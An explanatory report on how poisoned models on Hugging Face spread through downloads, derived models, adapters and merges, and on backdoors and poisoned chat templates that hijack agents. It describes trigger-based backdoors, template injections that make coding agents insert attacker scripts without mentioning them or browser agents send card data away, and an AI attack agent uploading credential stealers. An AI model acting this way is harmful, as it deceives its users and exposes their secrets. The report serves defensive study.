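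Spark NLP, the hub and software library, is also among the 449. Its *distilbert_base_multilingual_cased_sentiments_student_pr_1_pipeline* (2025) has almost the same name as lxyuan's classifier but is credited to another Hugging Face user, Lyubka. If it is a copy, users can download it from Spark NLP's own storage even after lxyuan changes or deletes the original.

On Hugging Face, 24 models were derived from the classifier, with 11,925 downloads between them. Those downloads are more than half of the total for all 419 derived models in the study, but under 2% of the classifier's own 655,000. One of the 24, *distilbert-new2*, is described as trained on "an unknown dataset" with about 60% accuracy, so it looks more like an exercise than a product. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors.

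The classifier also appeared in 82 Spaces. In at least some of them, the application loads the model on Hugging Face's servers, so a payload would run there. Visitors would see only a web page that classified their text.

If an attacker replaced lxyuan's file, the change would reach only some of these copies. Programs and Spaces that request `main` would get the new file the next time they loaded the model without an up-to-date cache. Existing container images and Spark NLP's copy would keep the old file until somebody rebuilt them. Derived models with their own full set of weights would also be unaffected, but an adapter that loads its base model by name would be exposed. Counting every place where a flagged model appears therefore overstates how far a new attack would spread in its first day.

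### What the study leaves out

A flag isn't proof of malice, so the study shows where a poisoned file could go, not where one has gone.

A model's name in code doesn't prove that anyone loads the model, either. The name may be in an abandoned student project, a list of options or a comment. Nguyen and colleagues searched code without running it, and describe their results as possible exposure rather than confirmed exploitation. Running thousands of unfamiliar programs with risky models would have been expensive and dangerous.

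The search could not cover private code, where companies keep most of the software that handles customers' data. It also missed programs that assemble a model's name while running, since the full name never appears in their files. The pattern analysis covered only Python. The study could greatly undercount the programs that load flagged models, or overcount them if most of the mentions are in dead code.

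### An estimate of reach

Suppose a model with 1,000,000 downloads a month stays poisoned for 18 hours, about as long as the fake Privacy Filter took to reach the top of the trending list. The calculation below estimates how many machines would run the payload.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads during the attack | 1,000,000 a month, spread evenly over 30 days | 25,000 |
| Distinct machines | One download in five comes from a different machine | 5,000 |
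| Machines that receive the poisoned revision | 90% do not pin | 4,500 |
| Machines that run the payload | 10% load the model unsafely | 450 |

Only the arithmetic here is certain. The model's popularity and the attack's length define the scenario. The other three assumptions are guesses about how people use models, though two of them can be compared with measurements.

Counting one in five downloads as a separate user probably overestimates the number of users. Kellas and colleagues found that popular repositories containing pickles had about 2.1 billion raw downloads a month in March 2025. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads across nearly the whole hub over 63 months, with each user counted at most once a day. If all of those had happened in a single year, they would average about 180 million a month, or 9% of the raw figure. If they were spread evenly over the 63 months,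 the share would be about 2%.

The real share for 2025 probably lies between these, which would put the number of distinct users in the example at 500 to 2,250 instead of 5,000. But a company with 100 servers behind one account or network address may count as one user, so the number of machines could still be well above 2,250. The percentages are averages for the whole hub, and a new model that people download by hand would have a higher share of distinct users.

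There is no direct measurement of how many programs pin a model version. The patterns in the Adelaide study suggest that most programs accept whatever the hub sends, which fits the assumption that 90% do not pin. If no programs pinned, the result would rise only from 450 to 500.

The share of unsafe loading depends on the payload. For remote code, the best available figure is that 48 of 554 load paths allowed it. That is about 9%, close to the assumed 10%, but it comes from public code that uses flagged models and may not apply to companies' private software. For a pickle, the share depends on how many machines still use an old version of PyTorch or turn off the restricted loader, and no public count exists. A backdoor in the weights needs no unsafe loading, so all 4,500 machines would run the altered model.

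Using the measured ranges for users and remote code, and still assuming that 90% don't pin, we estimate that a remote-code payload would run on the machines of roughly 40 to 175 users. The next table returns to the original assumptions and changes one at a time. Its ranges are judgments, and they are wide because the evidence is limited.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Machines that run the payload |
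|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from distinct machines | 20% | 2% to 50% | 45 to 1,125 |
| Machines that do not pin | 90% | 50% to 100% | 250 to 500 |
| Machines that load the model unsafely | 10% | 1% to 100% | 45 to 4,500 |

Unsafe loading has the largest effect on how many machines run the payload, changing the result by a factor of a hundred. The number of distinct machines has the second largest effect. Pinning changes the result only by a factor of two within this range, but it would matter much more if nearly everyone did it. At 99% pinning, only five machines in the example would run the payload.

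A longer attack would reach more victims, but doubling its length would less than double their number, because some of the later downloads would come from machines that already had the poisoned file.

The calculation covers only machines that download directly from the hub. Some of them build container images, and the poisoned file could then run wherever those images do. In the Adelaide study, about one in 45 of the GitHub repositories that mentioned a flagged model (111 of 5,040) published packages. Most affected machines would therefore probably not spread the file this way, but a single widely used image could add more victims than all the direct downloads combined.

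Other machines train derived models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from the Qwen family. That count grew by 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, people would publish about 135 to 160 new models during an 18-hour attack. One poisoned repository would affect only some of them, because many of their makers would have downloaded the base model before the attack, and the new models come from many different Qwen repositories.

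## What passes from a poisoned model into the models fine-tuned from it?

Fine-tuning starts by loading somebody else's model, so a poisoned parent can do harm before training begins. Its code can run on the training machine and steal whatever is there, or tamper with the new model. Its files can end up in the new model's repository, or the new model may keep downloading them from the parent's. Behavior trained into the parent's weights can also survive fine-tuning, although in some experiments it almost disappeared.

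### What an attacker gains from a training job

An attacker can usually steal more from a training job than from a program that only runs a model. The job needs the training data, which may include a company's customer records. On rented machines, it often has credentials for the cloud storage that holds the data and receives the finished model. It also needs a Hugging Face token to download restricted models or upload its own. Hugging Face's *Sharing* says the token is stored in the local cache by default, where a payload running under the same user account can read it. Hugging Face's instructions for saving a trained adapter include logging in and uploading it to the hub, so the token on a training machine will often have write permission.

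With that permission, an attacker can wait for the owner to publish the new model and then replace its files, though the owner might notice the change in the repository's history. Altering the training data or the weights while the job is running is harder to notice, because the owner then uploads the altered model and the history looks normal.

The same token may also give access to the owner's other repositories. An attacker could add a payload to an older, more popular model and steal tokens from people who fine-tuned it. A payload that repeated these steps automatically could spread from publisher to publisher. JFrog, HiddenLayer, and Zhao and colleagues reported payloads that stole data or opened remote access, but none that copied themselves into the victim's repositories.

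All of this requires code to run on the training machine. A job that loads only safetensors files and leaves remote code off avoids the usual ways a model can run code during loading, but the model it trains can still inherit other things from the parent.

### Files that the new model copies

A payload in the parent's pickle does not normally pass into the fine-tuned model's weights file. Loading the pickle runs the payload and returns the weights. The library then trains those weights and saves them to a new file, without the attacker's instructions. The new file might still be a pickle, which is a risky format, but it would not contain the payload. Someone who copies the parent's weights file without retraining it does copy the payload.

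This matters for the 43 flagged models among the 419 derivatives that Nguyen and colleagues found. The researchers suggest that the sentiment classifier's reported problem may have spread to its derivatives, because several triggered warnings about pickle imports. Such a warning doesn't show that a file contains a payload, and most of the derivatives had not been scanned. Nguyen and colleagues also found that of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, only a few dozen had a flagged parent. Most of the flags therefore probably came from the way people saved their models, though some of the parents may not have been scanned.

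Remote code is more likely to pass to fine-tuned models intact. When Transformers loads a model class from a publisher's Python file, it also registers the class for saving, as Hugging Face's source file *auto_factory* shows in a copy from July 2026. Saving the fine-tuned model then copies the Python file into the new folder, along with any neighboring files it imports. According to the source file *dynamic_module_utils*, Transformers also writes an `auto_map` entry that points to the copied class. Someone who fine-tunes the model can therefore publish the attacker's code under their own name without opening the file. Their users may turn on remote code because they trust the person who fine-tuned the model.

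The tokenizer and chat template usually carry over as well, because the new model has to receive text in the form its parent learned. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the template, so an instruction hidden in the template stays there unless someone edits it out.

### Files that the new model keeps downloading

Some derived models don't contain everything they need to run. The most common example is an adapter, a small set of trained weights that works only with its base model. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the small language model BERT takes up about 420 MB, while an adapter for it takes up about 260 KB. Leaving out the base model's weights makes the adapter easy to share, but every program that uses it has to get those weights separately.

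PEFT is Hugging Face's library for training adapters, and Transformers can load them directly. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, `from_pretrained` looks for a settings file called `adapter_config.json`. It reads the base model's name from the `base_model_name_or_path` field, loads that model and puts the adapter on top. The user needs to give only the adapter's name and may not realize that the program also downloads a model from another publisher.

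Suppose a developer trains an adapter in January on a clean base model. In June an attacker steals the base publisher's token and uploads a malicious revision. A program that then loads the adapter and requests the latest base files gets the malicious revision. A scan of the adapter's own repository would find only harmless files, because nothing in it has changed since January. A namespace takeover has the same effect if the base model's publisher has given up its name, because the adapter still contains the old address.

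The adapter's settings file has a field for the base model's revision, but it is empty in both of Hugging Face's examples. In the July 2026 code, filling it in would not pin the base model, because the automatic loader takes only the model's name from the file. A developer can pin the base model by loading it separately, with its own commit hash, and then attaching the adapter.

Remote code can create a similar link, because an `auto_map` entry can point to code in another repository. If someone copies a settings file with that entry into a derived model's repository, loading the new model will still fetch code from the parent's repository.

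Pinning the derived model doesn't pin this code. Hugging Face's library applies the model's revision to the code only when both are in the same repository. Otherwise, it fetches the newest version of the code unless the program sets a separate option, `code_revision`. A developer could read every file in a derived model, pin its commit hash and still run code that the parent's publisher uploaded later. Hugging Face's own example of pinning a custom model sets only `revision`, which would not be enough here.

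The library gives some warning. When it prompts for permission to run code from another repository, it shows that repository's name, and it logs a message when it downloads a new code file without a pinned revision. But setting `trust_remote_code=True` skips the prompt, and nobody may be reading the log of an automated job.

The two kinds of dependency respond differently when the parent changes:

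| What happens to the parent | Derived model with its own copy | Derived model that downloads from the parent |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker poisons it before the derived model is made | May copy the poisoned file | Downloads the poisoned file |
| An attacker poisons it afterwards | Keeps its clean copy | Downloads the poisoned file at a later load |
| The publisher repairs it | Keeps any poisoned copy | Downloads the repaired file at a later load |

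A live dependency exposes even models made long before the attack, but one repair can reach them all. If the models use copies instead, each maker has to find out about the problem and replace the file.

A developer can end an adapter's live dependency on its base model by merging the two. PEFT adds the adapter's changes to the base weights, and the developer saves the result as a complete model. The new file is much larger than the adapter, and nobody can separate the adapter from it. Later changes to the base model's weights don't affect the merged model, but it keeps any backdoor those weights contained when they were merged.

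### What conversion to another format removes

Converting a model's weights from pickle to safetensors removes the pickle's instructions, because safetensors has nowhere to store them. The weights don't change, so a backdoor in them would survive. Hugging Face describes the pickle and safetensors versions of an adapter file as interchangeable, since both store the same parameters. If the converted weights go back into the same repository, the Python files, the `auto_map` entry and the chat template also remain.

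Converting a model to GGUF drops the parent's Python code, because the format has no place for it. The new file keeps the weights, usually in compressed form, and can include the parent's chat template. Someone who downloads only the GGUF file avoids the parent's pickle and remote code, but could still get a harmful template or a backdoor in the weights.

The person doing the conversion is still at risk from a malicious pickle, as HiddenLayer's test of Hugging Face's conversion service showed.

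### Do backdoors survive more training?

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains backdoors with a small model that answers questions about capital cities. The user may suggest a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, but training teaches the model to answer Lima anyway. The attacker puts "Quartz ledger:" at the start of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. The model then accepts a wrong suggestion only when the question starts with that phrase. Ordinary tests won't reveal this unless the tester guesses the phrase.

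Researchers describe such a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wants when a prompt contains the trigger. Clean accuracy is how often it answers ordinary prompts correctly. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor aims for an attack success rate close to 100% and unchanged clean accuracy, which was about 88% in this example.

Fine-tuning can remove simple backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted several kinds of backdoor in small Qwen and Llama models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The simplest method, BadNet, uses a trigger that the attacker hasn't optimized. After fine-tuning, its persistence fell to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

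A stronger version, BadNet-CE, optimizes the trigger. It had a 100% success rate before the cleanup, but its persistence afterwards was 91% in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and only 4% in the one with 1.5 billion. So a backdoor that always works before fine-tuning may not survive it. The study's own method, P-Trojan, uses a trigger designed to survive later training, and its backdoors still worked after the cleanup.

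Users usually fine-tune a downloaded model to teach it a new task, not to remove a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested this case with a backdoor that responds to the length of the input and makes the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application gives it. The researchers planted the backdoor using a set of programming exercises, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by subject.

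The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so an owner who checked only accuracy would have had no reason for concern. A 40% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send repeated requests, because one successful answer can reveal the system prompt.

In another experiment, the backdoor became visible only after further training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the data used to train models from scratch, then trained the models further in a standard sequence of three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. This taught the models the expected format, and the backdoor began to work. The second stage, DPO, trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones. It left the backdoor's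 success rate almost unchanged. The third, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, sometimes lowered the rate slightly.

This backdoor was stronger in larger models, while BadNet-CE survived much better in the smaller Qwen model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one backdoor came from poisoned data mixed into the original training and the other from an attack on a finished model followed by a deliberate cleanup. But they make it hard to predict from a model's size whether a backdoor will survive. Both studies also used small models, and those trained from scratch scored close to chance on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, so results could be different for the much larger models that companies use.

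How well a backdoor survives further training also depends on how the attacker planted it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that initial success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data. The researchers then trained on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps, which could weaken a backdoor that made the model switch languages. How well the backdoor lasted varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training.

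Training an adapter leaves all of the base model's original weights unchanged, so it doesn't remove a backdoor from them. The adapter may stop the combined model from responding to a trigger, but anyone who turns it off or attaches a different one is again using the original backdoored model.

These experiments suggest that fine-tuning often weakens a crude backdoor but isn't a reliable way to clean a model. An attacker can test a backdoor against likely kinds of fine-tuning before publishing the model, but the person who downloads it usually doesn't know which trigger to test.

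### Merging and compression

Many derived models are made by merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned models without training on new data. Merging is popular because it takes little compute, but any of the models being combined could be poisoned. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) studies an attack in which a user downloads one malicious language model and merges it with clean models trained for other tasks. The merged model may inherit the malicious model's backdoor even though most of the models used were harmless.

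Other attacks make the backdoor appear only after the merge. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, MergeBackdoor, in which several models behave normally on their own but form a backdoored model when combined. Testing each model separately would not reveal the backdoor. The method assumes that the attacker controls every model in the merge, which is unlikely when users choose the models themselves. The 2026 paper therefore addresses the harder case in which the attacker controls only one of them.

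Researchers designed these attacks specifically for merging. The attacks show that a backdoor can survive merging, but not how often an ordinary backdoor would.

Compression usually stores each weight with less precision, so that the model fits on a smaller computer while behaving almost as before. There is no particular reason to expect this to erase a backdoor, since nothing in the process trains the model to ignore the trigger. But the rounding could weaken a backdoor that depends on very small differences between weights, so the survival rates from fine-tuning shouldn't be applied to compressed models.

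### Can anyone trace a model's parents?

If a popular base model turned out to be poisoned, Hugging Face would need a list of its descendants to warn their users. Uploaders can name a model's parent in the hub's `base_model` field, but *modelDNA* (2026) describes the field as optional, unverified and often missing. It cites Horwitz and colleagues, who found that more than 60% of models on the hub had no documented parent. Some of these are original models with no parent to name, so the share with a missing record must be lower.

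Nguyen and colleagues used this field to find their 419 derived models, so the true number is probably higher. If the undocumented models descended from flagged ones as often as the documented models did, there would be roughly 1,050 derived models. This estimate is more likely too high than too low, because many undocumented models have no parent.

Other files can fill some of the gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) looked for parents in the `_name_or_path` field of `config.json` and the `base_model` entry at the top of the README. Some parents were listed only in `config.json` and others only in the README, so searching just one file would have missed some of them.

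The text of a model card can also help identify a model's parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program on 2,055 derived models whose `base_model` entries had been removed. The program listed the model names mentioned in each card, in order of appearance. The correct parent was on the list for 54.3% of the models and first on it for 54.2%, while a trained method that used the network of links between models ranked the correct parent first for 44.2%. The test included only models with a known parent, and the makers of these models may write better documentation than most.

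All of these methods rely on what the uploader writes. A careless uploader may leave out the parent model, and a dishonest one may name a respected company's model instead. Research on tracing has the same weakness. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats models whose uploaders explicitly declare the base as the most reliable ground truth available for its tests.

Live dependencies are easier to trace, because the loader uses the names in an adapter's settings or an `auto_map` entry to find what to download. An adapter whose publisher named a false base model would probably fail to load or work badly. Hugging Face could search these settings and entries for every model that still downloads from a poisoned parent. These are also the models that a new attack can reach most quickly.

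For copied weights, the best alternative to a label is to compare the weights directly. Fine-tuning usually leaves enough of the parent's weights recognizable for a program to detect the relationship. *modelDNA* cites at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that found such traces after fine-tuning, merging or compression. After Reflection-70B was promoted as a breakthrough in fine-tuning in September 2024, users compared its weights with those of other models and found that the publisher's claims didn't hold up.

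*modelDNA* introduces a tool designed to avoid false accusations, even if it misses some relationships between models. That priority is sensible in disputes over who deserves credit for a model. After a poisoning, a missed relationship would be more serious than a false accusation, because users of an unidentified descendant would get no warning. Hugging Face might then want a more sensitive search, with people checking the doubtful matches.

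A `base_model` label names a derived model's parent but not the revision the maker used, so even a correct label may not settle whether the derived model is affected. If an attack lasted 18 hours, a model published the following week could have come from the poisoned revision or from a clean copy already in the maker's cache. The maker could find out from the commit hash in that cache, if the training machine still exists.

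## What can a malicious model do inside an agent or a model server?

A malicious model loaded on a laptop puts that laptop's files and passwords at risk. A company is more likely to load the model on a server that holds credentials for other systems and answers many users, so the same payload can do more damage there. Some people also connect a model to an agent, a program that turns the model's output into actions such as running commands or editing files. A model connected to an agent can be dangerous even if the model file runs no code of its own. Attackers have published models aimed at both servers and agents, but there is little public evidence of victims.

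### What a model server exposes

A model server is a program that keeps a model in memory and answers requests from other software. It often needs credentials for model storage and for the application's databases. Many operators supply these through environment variables, which a payload running inside the server can read.

Larger companies often run their servers on Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers across many machines. A container may hold a service-account token, which identifies it to the rest of the cluster. The damage a thief can do with the token depends on the permissions administrators gave it.

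Users' prompts pass through the server too. A payload that kept running could copy every customer's messages or change the answers.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how far an attacker can get from one such machine. According to Elastic, which makes security-monitoring software, the intrusion began in a Kubernetes container that processed datasets and reached several internal clusters. But the harmful file was a dataset, not a model, and capable AI agents carried out the later steps. A simple payload that copies passwords and exits would not have gone as far by itself.

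### What an agent exposes

An agent gives the model a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. When the model's output requests one of them, the agent runs it and returns the result to the model. The agent cannot reliably tell whether a request came from the user's task or from an instruction hidden in the chat template.

Coding agents usually run under the developer's own account, so they can read whatever the developer can. The container software company Docker describes malware called telemetry.js that exploited this access. It looked for a coding agent that the developer had already installed and signed in to (Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q), then used the agent to search for passwords and keys. All three have an option that lets them work without asking for approval, and the malware turned it on. Some developers turn it on themselves, because approving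 every file read gets tedious.

In that case, the malware was already on the computer and misused a normal agent. A poisoned model would instead give an agent harmful output. Those three products normally use models hosted by large companies, so a poisoned file from Hugging Face wouldn't affect them. Only agents that run a downloaded model are at risk.

### How attackers poison a chat template

The chat template is a convenient starting point for an attacker who wants to control a model's output, because changing it requires no training. In July 2025, the company Pillar Security described this attack under the name "Poisoned GGUF Templates" and warned that an attacker could also make a repository's web page display a clean template.

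In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel and Cohen of Pillar Security and two Fujitsu researchers measured how well the attack works. In their version, the attacker downloads a legitimate GGUF file, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and publishes the result without changing the weights.

The lines added to the template check whether the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. If it doesn't, the template produces exactly the same text as the original. If it does, the template puts the attacker's instruction at the beginning, before the application's system prompt. Models learn in training to give instructions there high priority. The attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims would type anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to contact them.

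*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a simpler version that adds the attacker's instruction to the system prompt without checking for a phrase first. According to Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a GGUF template can also contain instructions for using tools and text that begins the model's reply, so an attacker has several places to hide something.

A republished GGUF file would not look unusual, because developers of large models typically release full-size weights and other people make the compressed GGUF versions that most users run. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026.

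A template can also attack the server directly by running Python code if the software doesn't restrict it. According to an undated JFrog page, the only publicly known case for GGUF files was a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python library for running these models, and version 0.2.72 fixed it. Fogel and colleagues' attack doesn't depend on any flaw, because the template does its normal job of preparing text, so a fully updated server is still exposed.

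### How well the hidden instructions worked

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with a clean template and with a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger phrase. This let them check that neither the phrase nor the poisoned template changed the answers much by itself.

In the first test, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. In the other tests, the trigger was "include references if relevant", and the instruction was to insert the attacker's web address into the reply.

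| What the researchers measured | Clean template, no trigger | Poisoned template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Replies with a visible link | 0% | 90% |
| Replies with a link hidden in a comment | 0% | 81% |
| Replies with an encoded link | 0% | 67% |

The wrong answers were hard to spot. One model wrote that Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was priest.

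The results behind these averages varied widely between models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave almost no correct answers once the attack was active, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still got 68% right. The Qwen3 model's resistance did not extend to the link test, where it inserted the visible link every time. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80% for links, but this is true only of the visible and hidden links, not the encoded ones.

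The tests on four inference engines (the programs that run a model) covered only three of the eighteen models. The results differed by less than five percentage points on average from those in llama.cpp, the engine used for the main tests. A small difference is expected, since each engine applies the template before the model receives any text. The researchers also added the trigger phrase to the prompts themselves, so the success rates don't measure how often real users would type it.

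### Tests on agents

The researchers then tested three models on two collections of simulated agent tasks, in a total of 3,868 runs. In AgentDojo, an attack succeeded if the agent achieved the attacker's goal while working on another task, such as banking or travel. In Agent Security Bench, it succeeded if the agent used a tool that the attacker had added.

| Model | AgentDojo, attack active | Agent Security Bench, clean template | Agent Security Bench, attack active |
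|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

In AgentDojo, the attack succeeded at most 0.8% of the time without the trigger. In Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool fairly often even with a clean template, and the attack only doubled that rate.

The paper's conclusion that poisoned templates "reliably hijack" agents seems fair for Mistral-8B but too strong for Qwen3-8B, where about four in five attacks failed. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before acting. In nearly half of the failed AgentDojo attacks on it, that reasoning covered only the user's task, not the hidden instruction. In another 28%, the model reached its output limit before taking any action.

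Fogel and colleagues don't regard this as a safety feature, because Qwen3-8B rarely refused the instruction outright. They gave only the other two models a ready-made tool request to copy, and they expect the same help would have raised Qwen3-8B's rate substantially, so the comparison between the three models is not entirely fair.

Defenses built for agents did little against poisoned templates. Most of them mark emails, web pages and other incoming data as untrusted, but a poisoned template puts its instruction outside that data. One defense reduced the attack success rate for Mistral-8B in Agent Security Bench from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

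### Two complete attacks

Fogel and colleagues also ran the attack from start to finish on two widely used agents. The first, Browser Use, operates a web browser for its user. They asked it to buy two items from a fake shop with a fake credit card. The template's trigger was a pair of labels that appear on a payment form, so the user did not have to type anything special.

In all four runs, the agent sent the card number, security code and personal details to the researchers' server as soon as the form appeared, then completed the purchase as usual. In three other runs, the agent only researched products, never reached the payment page, and sent nothing.

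The second was OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The researchers asked it to build a web application and then to "make it production ready". That phrase triggered an instruction to add a line that loads a script from the attacker's server. The agent added the line in all five runs with the phrase and did not mention it when describing its work. It did not add the line in the five runs without the phrase.

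When someone opened the finished application, the script sent login tokens from their browser to the researchers. One token gave access to the developer's working environment. An attack like this could reach people who have never downloaded a model, since visiting a website built by a poisoned coding agent would be enough.

These tests used the researchers' own servers and very few runs. They show that the attack can work in real agent software, but four or five successes are too few to estimate how often it would work with other tasks or models.

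Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. The company decided the problem was not a vulnerability in its own system, but said it would consider the issue in future changes.

### Poisoned templates on the open hub

By late 2026, attackers had published models that used both kinds of template attack, with and without a trigger phrase. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports on a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. Düzgün, who publishes on a site called Malspark, found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

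ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes a scan in which Düzgün read 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün looked for templates that secretly add instructions and for data hidden after the weights in a GGUF file. A scan like this could miss an instruction that looks like ordinary template text.

Five models in 3.27 million is fewer than two per million, well below the earlier range of 10 to 400 malicious repositories per million. But that range came mostly from code that runs during loading, which Düzgün's search was not designed to find. The result suggests that crude template attacks were still rare in November 2026.

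### A program planted first, a command added later

Two of the five models came from an account called Mir2k and accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. The account advertised them as "uncensored", which usually means a model has been altered to refuse fewer requests. It also created twelve empty repositories named after models people expected companies to release soon.

The attacker had attached a Windows program to the end of each model file. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed at the start of the file, so it ignored the program and the models worked normally. Safetensors doesn't allow this trick, because its loader rejects a file with extra data at the end. But a safetensors repository still has a chat template in a separate file, so the part of the attack that uses the template would work there.

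Both templates were clean at first. Days later, on 26 November, the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, Windows' command-line program. Anyone who copied and ran the command would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The attacker replaced the templates twice that day. The first version looked for the model in one fixed folder, while the second searched all of the user's files. The attacker may have realized that the first would often fail.

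The program, which Düzgün calls ollie, is a remote access trojan. It can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take webcam pictures and mine cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. The user has to run the command to start the program. Loading the model or chatting with it does not start it (*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, 2026).

That requirement probably kept the number of infections well below the number of downloads. A command at the start of every answer, even an answer about cooking, would make many people suspicious. But people who run models at home are used to copying commands, and some might take it for a setup step.

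Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November has the hidden program but not the template that shows the command. Düzgün counted 1,946 downloads only a day after the change, so many of them must have been of the earlier, harmless version unless downloads surged on the last day.

### Instructions for coding agents

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and had 482 downloads between them. They were identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the account also published a copy on Ollama. None of them contained a hidden program.

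When a message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script from a website the attacker had hacked, then run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

If the agent runs commands without asking for approval, this attack could work as soon as the user asks an ordinary question. 黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that it needs no manual confirmation, but an agent that asks for approval before each command would show the download to the user, who could refuse it. An ordinary chat program has no command line, so the instruction would have no effect beyond perhaps an odd reply.

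The model's small size also makes success less certain. In Fogel and colleagues' tests, the smallest Llama model inserted the visible link in only 39% of replies, compared with 100% for the largest. Their agent tests used models with at least 8 billion parameters. A 1.7-billion-parameter model might often fail to write a correct tool request, and relatively few people would choose such a small model for a coding agent.

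### Has anyone confirmed the findings?

Everything known about the two campaigns comes from Düzgün. ThreatRoundup and the press reports repeat Düzgün's findings and don't describe any analysis of their own. Düzgün published the trojan's fingerprint and the names of the repositories, so anyone who kept copies of the files can check the account.

According to 黃, Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November. The removal gives the report some support but doesn't confirm its details, since a company may remove a suspicious repository before studying it fully.

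The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is misleading. Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody has publicly identified a person or agent that ran either payload. The count had risen to 2,807 by the time of the removal. The extra 379 downloads came after the attacker changed the Mir2k templates, so they carry more risk than the earlier ones, but some may have come from security researchers and scanners reacting to the news.

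### An agent that attacked model servers

On 24 November 2026, an AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model that targeted servers. *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, a post by JFrog, covers the case, and ThreatRoundup gives a detailed summary. The model's files contained a credential stealer with three ways to start: remote code, a pickle, and a chat template that tried to run Python.

By default, up-to-date software blocks two of the three attacks. PyTorch's restricted loader stops the pickle, and Transformers stops the template from running code. A server that handles templates without such restrictions would still be exposed. Any program that allowed remote code would also be exposed, because it would run the stealer before reading any weights.

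The payload collected environment variables, any Kubernetes token, and details of the machine, including its graphics cards. It then uploaded everything to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using an access token stored in the payload. Many companies allow their model servers to connect to Hugging Face, so an administrator watching the network could easily overlook the upload.

By testing the model, the agent exposed its own secrets and its list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks, and that it was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent was also operating a phishing server, which imitates a real website to steal passwords.

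Five hours later, the same account, now renamed, uploaded a second model, mistral-7b-utterance. The model contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. It searched for folders where servers store models and for the settings of particular databases and messaging software. This combination suggests that the attacker was targeting one specific model-serving platform, in which case a single download by the right company would have been enough.

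No victim is known, and because JFrog could inspect the repositories that received the stolen data, this is better evidence than usual that the attack failed. The payload could still have run on a server but been unable to upload anything. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent, so it isn't clear whether this was a crime or a test of one company's defenses.

### How far has this spread into real deployments?

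The evidence is strongest for servers. In the fake Qwen2 campaign, Pluto Security saw nine computers start mining cryptocurrency for the attacker, apparently after loading a malicious model. For agents, the evidence covers only downloads.

| Attack | What researchers have demonstrated | What anyone has observed outside a test |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs when a server loads a model | Takeovers of test deployments at Google and Microsoft | Nine computers mining, and the ARTEX agent infecting its own machine |
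| An attacker moves from one server to others | No full demonstration that started with a malicious model | The Hugging Face intrusion, which started with a dataset |
| A template urges the user to run a program | Inserted links in Fogel and colleagues' tests | Two models with 1,946 downloads, no known victim |
| A template makes an agent run a tool | Success in 16% to 83% of simulated attacks, depending on the model and test | Three models with 482 downloads, no known victim |
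| A coding agent adds harmful code to an application | Five of five runs with OpenHands | No known case |

No public report shows a deployed agent carrying out an instruction from a poisoned model. The poisoned models that researchers have found had few downloads, so it is plausible that few or no agents carried out instructions from them.

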